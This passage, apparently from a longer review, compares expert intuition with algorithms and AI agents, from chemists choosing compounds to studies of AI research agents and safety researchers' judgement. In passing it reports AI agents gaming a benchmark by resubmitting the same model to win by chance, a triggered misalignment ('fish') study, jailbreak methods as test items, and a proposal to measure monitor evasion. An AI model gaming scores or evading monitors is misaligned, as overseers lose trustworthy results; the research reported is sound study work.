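Kutchukian and colleagues put 227 fragments into more than one batch to see whether the chemists would repeat their choices. On a scale from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical), a chemist's two sets of choices had an average similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the choices of two different chemists. The share of fragments a chemist accepted ranged from 7% to 97%. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, and they rejected most of those.

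An earlier experiment at the drug company Pharmacia had found much the same. Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram had 13 chemists review about 22,000 compounds that the company was considering acquiring (*Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*, 2004). The chemists worked through lists of about 2,000 compounds and struck out any they found undesirable. They didn't know that every list also contained the same 250 compounds, which a very experienced colleague had already rejected.

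In a column on the study, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe reports that any two chemists rejected the same compound only about 23% of the time, or 28% for the planted compounds. Chemists who saw the planted compounds again in a second list rejected them only 50% of the time. Lowe adds that reviewing 2,000 compounds is tedious and may have dulled the chemists' judgement, though the lists weren't long by industry standards.

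Lowe (2015) describes how he sorts a list of compounds at sight. One looks fine, another resembles something he has worked on, and a third is unlike anything he has seen in his career. This is very close to Klein's account of recognition, and the Pharmacia figures suggest how unreliable such judgments can be.

Chemists can disagree without choosing badly. Kutchukian and colleagues argue that many starting points can lead to a drug, so chemists may reasonably prefer the ones that suit their own skills. Neither study checked whether the chosen compounds led to any progress toward a drug. But differences in skill can't explain why chemists often contradicted their own earlier choices. If their recognition were reliable, they would have judged the same compound the same way each time.

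Such noise can be harmful because a quick rejection affects more than one compound. Lajiness and colleagues point out that once a chemist removes a compound from a list, the team effectively stops considering similar ones too. A researcher who quickly dismisses an idea for an experiment may likewise never consider its variants.

### Fifty chemists and an algorithm

In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) scored chemists' choices against real results. They built an online game in which players looked for the highest-yielding conditions for one palladium-catalysed reaction by choosing a base, a solvent, a temperature, a concentration and a ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal and changes how it behaves). The team had already run all 1,728 combinations in the laboratory, so the game could return the measured yield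 for any choice.

Fifty people played, including graduate students, professors, and engineers and chemists at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb. Each played alone, without books or online help, and could run five experiments per round for up to 20 rounds, enough to test about 6% of the combinations. The algorithm played the same game 50 times, also in rounds of five, starting each time from five random combinations.

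The algorithm uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting when each test is expensive. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the yields measured so far. For every untried combination, the model gives a predicted yield and a margin of uncertainty, which is wider for combinations unlike those already tried.
2. Score each untried combination by its expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best yield so far, counting any worse result as zero.
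3. Run the combinations that score highest, add their yields to the data and start again.

If the model predicts a yield μ with uncertainty σ, and the best yield so far is b, the score is

EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ and φ are the same functions as in the formula for the knowledge gradient. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. One combination has a predicted yield of 72% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and another has a predicted yield of 65% with a standard deviation of 15. The first scores 2.2 and the second 3.8, so the algorithm tests the second, even though its yield will probably be lower.

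This is an extreme form of option comparison, since the algorithm scores well over a thousand candidates before every round. The chemists' first five experiments nevertheless gave higher yields than the algorithm's, which were chosen at random (p = 0.0035). Beating random choice is a low bar, but it shows that their experience helped. After the fifth round, the algorithm was ahead on average.

The algorithm's results were also more consistent. It found the best yield in all 50 runs, usually within ten rounds, while 28 of the 50 players came within 1% of it and 18 ended more than 5% short. Still, the players did much better than chance. Three combinations gave the best yield, and 100 random experiments would have included at least one of them only about 16% of the time. Shields trained as a synthetic chemist, and Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial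 intelligence* (2021) quotes him saying that chemists are "pretty good at tackling these problems on their own".

Some of the players' shortfall came from stopping early. Most of them didn't use all 20 rounds, in some cases because they believed they had found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues recalculated the players' average on the favorable assumption that everyone who stopped early would have reached a 100% yield in the next round. Even then, the players only matched the algorithm. Satisficing seems to have hurt these players' results.

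The best combinations also relied on a less conventional ligand, which the algorithm found quickly. Shields and colleagues think chemists may favour ligands they know from similar reactions. According to *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future*, chemists usually start from conditions that worked for similar reactions and then vary one factor at a time. This is efficient when the usual conditions are good, but it can miss two unusual choices that work only together.

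Shields and colleagues started the algorithm with the players' first choices instead of random ones, which helped at the beginning but made little difference later. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the algorithm offers an expert several promising and clearly different experiments and the expert picks one. This relies on people being better at choosing from a short list than at setting exact values.

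### Newer comparisons

Nobody seems to have repeated the game with new chemists. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* that direct comparisons with human experts remain scarce, and they have released a platform for recording human choices. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) still cites the 2021 game as its example of chemists competing with an algorithm. In a more recent campaign that the review describes, the algorithm reached a yield of 88% after testing 107 of 4,500 formulations, but it was compared with random sampling, which reached 75%, rather than with chemists.

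The few other comparisons with people are small. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes one in which experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while a well-tuned algorithm needed ten. *ChemBOMAS* (2025) reports a yield of 96% for a system that combines language models with Bayesian optimisation, against 15% for a chemist who varied one factor at a time. That result comes from the system's own developers and concerns a single reaction, so it is weak evidence about chemists in general.

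MacKnight and colleagues also found that leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on five sets of reactions where the only aim was to maximise one number. Their advantage grew when good conditions were rare. The language models started with chemical knowledge from their training, somewhat as the game's players started with experience. But all the reaction data came from published work, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers.

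Alignment researchers face a choice like the chemists' game when they tune a training run. The settings form a fixed list, one number measures success, and they may run dozens of tests, so an algorithm would probably serve them better than intuition. But the invented researcher has only two runs before her meeting, which keeps her within the first round, where the chemists did better than the algorithm. She is also trying to explain a result, and no list of combinations contains every experiment that might explain it.

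### Popular ingredients

Chemists could have good reasons for favouring familiar ingredients, such as lower cost or a better chance of success. Jia, Lynch and colleagues tested this in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), for a family of crystals that chemists grow from metal oxides using organic molecules called amines. A public database held 5,010 such structures, made with 415 amines. The 70 most popular amines appeared in 79% of the structures.

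The team bought 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare or missing from the database. The two groups cost about the same. The team planned ten reactions for each amine, with randomly chosen acidity and quantities, and carried out 548 in all. Seventeen of the 27 popular amines (63%) produced a good crystal at least once, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the popular amines showed no sign of working better.

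The chemists' notebooks showed that they had the same habit when choosing conditions. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, almost all at pH 8, the value in a published recipe. In the random trials, reactions worked over a wide range of pH and more often at higher values.

Feedback didn't correct these habits, although it was clear and reasonably quick. A chemist who uses popular amines gets plenty of good crystals, but she learns nothing from them about the amines she never tried. Someone working under Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition can therefore know well what works and have no idea whether something else would work equally well. Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, who led the work with others, call themselves and their colleagues "creatures of habit" in *Rolling the dice again* (Springer Nature Communities).

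The chemists' habits also affected what a computer could learn from their records. Jia and colleagues trained some models on reactions that people had chosen and others on a slightly smaller number of randomly chosen reactions, then tested them all on 110 new reactions. The best model trained on human choices predicted 69% of the outcomes correctly, and the best one trained on random choices predicted 79%. Of the reactions that succeeded, the first model identified 46% and the second 85%. A company that trains an AI system on its researchers' past experiments could have the same problem, because the records contain few examples of the kinds of experiments the researchers didn't think were worth trying.

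This does not make random choice a good general method. The team centred their random values on the published recipe and excluded physically unreasonable ones, so human knowledge had already narrowed the search. Schrier and Norquist say better sampling strategies exist. Using a standard choice can also make results easier to compare, as when the head of the immunology laboratory wanted to use the same kind of tissue as a laboratory he admired. An alignment researcher who uses the same small model as everyone else may do so for that reason, or because it was the first model she thought of.

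### What the tests left out

All three tests of individual chemists took away things they would normally rely on, so a defender of expert judgement can fairly say that the chemists were at a disadvantage. Kutchukian and colleagues withheld biochemical data, and the Pharmacia chemists had to judge thousands of compounds in bulk. The players in the game couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, whereas MacKnight and colleagues note that scientists routinely search the literature before they start.

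Restoring the context might help less than this suggests. Published reactions mostly record popular choices, so a literature search might not have led the players to the less conventional ligand. More information might not lead chemists to use more cues, either. Kutchukian and colleagues cite research in which judges used all the available information in a simulated courtroom but only a small part of it in a real one.

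The format of the tasks is a more serious limitation for studying how researchers choose. Chemists who must accept or reject each compound in a list will look like serial evaluators, however they would choose on their own. Other studies require chemists to compare options. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* describes one in which Choung and colleagues showed 35 medicinal chemists pairs of molecules and asked which they would rather pursue, expecting a quick answer based on feeling. These comparisons rely on the same kind of intuition. A chemist can compare two molecules on a single cue that she couldn't name, so finding that chemists use a few cues they don't report is consistent with recognition but doesn't rule out comparison.

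## AI and alignment researchers' judgement put to the test

The chemists' game worked because somebody had already run every reaction in it. Nobody can do that for alignment research, but since 2025 several groups have tested judgement in AI research in other ways. Some tests measure success by comparing a choice with the experiment's actual result, while others measure agreement with what experienced researchers preferred or did. None of the tests records whether a person considered one option or several, so they give almost no direct evidence about how people choose.

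### Which of two ideas works better

The clearest measure of success comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot past its safety training, and asked which one scored higher on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). Each pair came from a single paper, which had already compared the two methods under the same conditions.

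Twenty-five researchers who work on language models judged 45 of these pairs, on topics they knew. Five people judged each pair and took nine minutes on average. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what chance would give.

The experts' votes matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. This is only weak evidence that they shared a mistaken opinion, because each vote counts towards its own majority, and five people tossing coins would match theirs about 69% of the time. Wen and colleagues also give 60.0%, the score of the best expert on each topic, as a ceiling on human performance. They picked those experts after seeing the scores, and each topic had only about nine pairs. The best of five coin-tossers would average about 69% on nine pairs. These figures give no sign that any of the experts could tell which idea would win.

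Researchers' intuition may still be useful. Every idea in the test was good enough to appear in a paper, so the experts never saw the bad ideas that intuition might be best at rejecting. They also worked from short summaries, whereas a researcher choosing her own experiment knows her model and her data.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with a search of older papers. On the same 45 pairs, this system was right 64.4% of the time. It beat the experts by seven pairs, or about 1.5 standard errors, so its lead could be luck. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is much firmer evidence that predicting these results can be learned. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about 52%.

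The fine-tuned model's score suggests that results of this kind are at least partly regular, as Kahneman and Klein require for intuition, so the experts may have lacked practice. A working researcher who gets 300 clear results a year, as assumed earlier, would need 20 years to see 6,000 cases.

Wen and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using only reasoning that had led to the right answer. Accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound even when the answer was right. This is a small example of the risk of training a model on stated reasons, although these were the model's own, not an expert's. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes similar training for much smaller models, with pairs taken from public leaderboards.

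The experts also seem to have been impressed by mathematics. When Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, the experts often chose it anyway. Garriga-Alonso described the same weakness in himself.

### How far safety researchers agree

Many proposals in alignment research have no benchmark that could settle which is better, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement. TASTE is a different test from TasteVal and rTaste. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed a test for. One proposal in reply was to measure whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully when it can observe the system from inside, for example by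 noticing delays.

Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within the pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, and how this varied with the first researcher's confidence.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
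|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement was 53% before discussion, hardly better than chance, and fell slightly afterwards, so discussion alone didn't help. Two people who talk can settle on a view that the other two don't share. Baig and colleagues emphasise the improvement to 68%, which was the agreement for strongly confident judgements after discussion. That figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so its standard error is about six points.

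The transcripts show that researchers disagreed partly because they had different views of how well particular techniques would work, and partly because one of them had misread the proposal. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from inconsistency in each person's own judgement, since chemists often contradicted their own earlier choices.

Baig and colleagues built the final benchmark from pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each proposal from the other two researchers and compared those scores. Agreement is 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

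The 77% applies to the pairs on which somebody had a strong opinion. A researcher choosing between two decent proposals should expect her colleagues to agree with her about half the time. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so even where the researchers agree, we don't know whether they are right.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues also had the models score one proposal at a time, as a person does in serial evaluation, and Fable 5 did almost as well, at 58%. In the side-by-side comparisons, changing the order of the proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. This evidence covers only models judging proposals, but it is a rare case of the same judge evaluating the same options both ways.

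### Next steps judged in hindsight

Anthropic tested actual next-step decisions in its June 2026 analysis, using records of sessions from January to March in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It identified 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed several Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of cases, and the step from Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 64%.

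In all 129 moments, the researcher's choice had room for improvement, which gave the models an advantage. A club player would likewise often find a better move than a grandmaster if tested only on positions where the grandmaster had blundered. Anthropic warns about this selection bias, and repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

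Together, the two results allow a rough estimate of how Mythos Preview would do on ordinary decisions. If it wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% of the time elsewhere, it beats the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of her decisions are detours, which would make her an unusually bad researcher.

The judge's hindsight is a separate problem. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the analysis relies on the judge's estimate of how they would have turned out, and the judge knew which direction had eventually worked for the researcher. It might prefer a suggestion that resembled that direction, even if nobody could have known at the time that it was better.

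A detour can be the right choice. An hour's check with a 20% chance of saving a week is worth making, though it will usually look like a waste. A judge who saw only the first few messages after Betley's question about human values might well have called the question a detour.

The rise from 51% to 64%, a difference of about two standard errors, is more informative than either figure alone because the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that models are getting better at avoiding steps that will later look wrong.

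### Experiments that follow from the situation

Some experiments follow so directly from a result that most researchers would think of them. If researchers mostly recognise what to do next, a large share of the experiments in published papers should be of this kind, and an AI model trained on the literature should be able to guess them.

In an informal 2026 test, one researcher took four recent alignment papers, had Claude Opus 4.8 hide every finding except the main one, and asked seven models to propose the missing experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals at a time, and Opus 4.8 judged which ones matched a hidden experiment. Together the models recovered 8 of 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 10 of 12 from another, 7 of 9 from a third and 2 of 7 from the fourth.

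The fourth paper followed up on the discovery of emergent misalignment. Its main finding was that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes can seem well behaved until a question mentions fish or the sea. The models being tested guessed that the researchers would vary the share of poisonous recipes and check whether further safety training removed the effect. The models did not predict five experiments about inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers instruct a model to misbehave while training it on bad data, so that it is less likely to misbehave without the instruction.

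Varying the dose of bad data is a typical action in Klein's sense, since anyone who has seen similar papers would think of it. The inoculation experiments required connecting the result with a different line of work, because most people wouldn't think of inoculation prompting when reading about fish recipes, even if they had read many fine-tuning papers.

The score of 8 out of 8 makes the first paper look more predictable than it was, because it pools hundreds of proposals from seven models. When each model could propose only four experiments, the best recovered 2.2 of the eight on average and the weakest 0.2. Most of the right experiments may be obvious, but many others are too, and a researcher with two nights before a meeting is closer to the position of a model limited to four proposals.

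One commenter pointed out that the test reported two models as having memorised a paper that came out after their training data ended. The tester agreed that the memory check was poor, though neither of them thought memorisation explained the results. The commenter worried more that the test used few papers and samples, and that better instructions might have improved the models' performance. He also doubted that most research consists of a main finding followed by supporting experiments. He had found that many papers could reasonably have gone in several directions, which makes a wrong guess hard to grade.

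That last objection is the most serious. One model proposed reversing the fish paper's dataset, so that the fish recipes were harmless and the others poisonous. This sounds like a good experiment, but it counted as a miss because it wasn't in the paper. The test measures agreement with what one team published, and a proposal that differs from a good paper may still be good.

Kanke avoided the problem by trying to run every proposed experiment. He gave six models seven new papers on language processing, and the models, working alone or in teams, proposed 415 small experiments. Separate AI agents then attempted all of them, and three models judged the results. Again, many of the proposals followed from the situation. Kanke had models list obvious follow-ups from each paper alone, and 44% of the 415 experiments matched a listed follow-up. One paper presented a faster way to generate text, with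 an argument in an appendix that the method was correct. All eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of that argument.

In Kanke's study, the experiment that a model ranked highest among its five was more likely than a random pick to match the one that judges later valued most. But Kanke found no evidence that it was more likely to match than the experiment the model had written down first. Handball players also gained little from naming several options. Kanke's study covered only seven papers, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from ranking.

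The results of such a study depend on how it defines success. Each model had to state in advance a threshold that its result would pass. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which proposed most of the experiments that reviewers considered original, passed their thresholds in 25% of sound experiments, compared with 52% for two of the Claude models. The GPT models had usually set a stricter statistical test. In one case, four proposals described much the same experiment and all four results supported the hypothesis, but one failed because its threshold was 8 percentage points and the others' was 5. Scoring researchers by how often their predictions come true would push them towards experiments whose results they already know.

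Papers also leave out much of what happened during a project. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, tried to recover it from Git, which programmers use to keep a dated record of code changes. They had a language model read the records of 599 projects behind papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and group the changes into 13,271 decisions about methods and experiments. Researchers kept 76% of these decisions until the end of the record, and replaced or abandoned the rest.

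This record contains only the options that somebody coded, so it can't show whether a researcher considered others. The projects are also unusual, because only about 4% of the papers had a detailed enough history.

Gong and colleagues then tested how well a small model could predict the next decision in a new project from the first one, two or three decisions. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for how closely it matched what the researchers did next, so this test also measures agreement with the researchers.

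| What the model had to help it | Average similarity (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 |
| General lessons from other projects' final papers | 1.33 |
| The histories of two similar projects | 1.44 |
| General lessons from other projects' histories | 1.62 |

Final papers didn't help at all, which suggests they leave out most of what someone needs to learn how researchers choose. When Gong and colleagues shuffled the order of the decisions before drawing lessons, most of the gain from the lessons disappeared. The general lessons mostly describe a state a project can be in and what to do about it, such as building a small test problem when several causes could explain a result. They helped more than two detailed cases did, and Klein likewise thinks experts rely more on types of situation than on particular memories. But even the best score was less than half of the maximum, so most next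 decisions were far from predictable.

### Agents that choose before they run

Engineers who build AI research agents have to specify how the agent chooses its next experiment, so they can test one method of choosing against another. Two recent agents choose in ways that resemble the two accounts.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, modified an agent that writes and improves programs for machine learning tasks. The agent normally writes one change to its best program, runs it and records the score. They had it write 15 possible changes instead. A language model compared these two at a time in a knockout tournament, taking earlier results into account, and the agent ran only the winner. In a second version, the agent first ran small pilot experiments to inform the comparison.

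The agent had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 tasks, and its results were scored on a scale where 1 equals the best published result.

| How the agent chose its next change | Average score |
|---|---|
| No comparison | 0.684 |
| Compared 15 candidates by reasoning | 0.711 |
| Compared them after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Ran all 15 and kept the best, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |

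This measures success and is good evidence that comparing options can help. Reasoning alone gave the agent about 42% of the gain it could have had by running everything, and pilots raised this to 70%. With either version, the agent needed only about 15 hours to reach the score it otherwise reached in 24.

The agent had plenty to gain from comparing options, though, because its ordinary choice was on average no better than a random pick from the 15. Comparison helps less when the first option is already better than average, as it is for chess masters. Foster and colleagues didn't test people, so their study doesn't show how much a tournament would improve on an experienced researcher's first idea.

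Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built an agent whose method is much closer to Klein's model. When it considers a research direction, it looks for relevant lessons from its earlier experiments. If they are enough to decide, it pursues, revises or rejects the direction, as Klein's commanders do with an option. If they aren't, the agent works out what it is missing and runs a pilot of at most 120 seconds to find out, whereas a commander would imagine the action.

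On 25 machine learning topics, the agent averaged 0.674 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.596 for the best rival system. Without its pilots it scored 0.565, and without its stored experience 0.506, so it needed both to beat that rival. It started each topic with no experience and built up its store as it worked. A language model awarded the scores for the quality of the code, the experiments and the conclusions. The scores are evidence that the agent did better research overall, but only indirect evidence that it chose better experiments.

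Nobody has run the two agents on the same tasks, so their scores don't show whether a tournament beats judging one direction at a time. In both studies, small pilot experiments improved the results.

### Many attempts against a few ideas

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared AI agents with safety researchers on a task with a measurable outcome. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for up to 48 hours, looking for a training method that would reduce it without making the model less capable. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents produced 1,601 methods in all.

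For seven of the ten problems, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't regard the comparison as direct. People also contributed only about four ideas per problem, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods. If the agents' methods and the people's ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four about 97% of the time, and would win on all seven problems about 83% of the time. So the agents could have won every comparison without having better ideas than the people.

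The result measures success, since the agents' best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't seen. It shows that many quick attempts with feedback can find good methods when a benchmark exists, but it isn't evidence that agents have better taste than researchers.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents may no longer need human direction on problems like these, or the starting point may matter little when an agent can abandon it after half an hour.

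The agents were instructed to compare options, ranking a few candidate methods before every attempt, but their choices were still not unusual. In the work on flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, which came from an influential 2023 paper. Chemists used popular amines in much the same way. On some problems, the agents switched approaches when another one scored better. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and how well they did.

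The agents also had to describe and justify each method in a short paper before they saw its result, and couldn't change the paper later. Few human researchers leave such a record. It means that nobody rewrote the stated reasons to fit the outcome, though it doesn't prove that those reasons produced the choice.

### What cheap runs leave to choose

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent in their study cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips. Anthropic writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still takes compute. In its example, a fault had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Because the tests took so little human time, no one had much reason to think hard about which setting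 to test first.

When one task becomes faster, the order in which a researcher should do her tasks can change. The benign control came last of the invented researcher's three checks because it took 20 hours, 16 of them spent writing the harmless dataset. If an agent writes the dataset and she spends half an hour checking it, the control takes 4.5 hours. Dividing 4.5 by the control's 40% chance of ending the project gives 11.3, which is lower than the 13.3 for new seeds, so the control moves up to second.

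With two chips, she would read the transcripts first and then, if they gave her no reason to drop the project, run the seeds and the control at the same time. That takes 4.1 hours on average, compared with 6.0 hours if she runs them one after the other, and uses only about 1.3 more hours of chip time. When running both uses so little extra compute, it hardly matters which idea she has first, because she can try both.

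However, agents also make it easier to come up with ideas. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. Foster and colleagues built their tournament because an agent can propose many more changes than it can run. If every researcher can produce 50 plausible experiments in a morning, somebody has to decide which ones get compute, and will probably compare them, as some of the code reviewers compared the changes on their list.

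Researchers also have to read the results. An agent would take a night to run ten variants of the invented researcher's experiment, and she would then need five hours to read the results, at half an hour each. She could have a model score the answers instead, but a faulty scorer had already misled her.

More runs also produce more results that look real by chance. A researcher who tries 20 variants that make no difference, and tests each at the usual 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to exploit this by submitting the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. This accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the team confirmed.

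Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, leave agents to search for methods that score well on them, and then refine what the agents find. People would get slow feedback on their choice of benchmark, because a bad one can look fine until a model behaves badly in use. Some failures are also too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Until Betley asked his question, nobody had a test for emergent misalignment, and an agent improving scores on the existing tests would have had no reason to write one.
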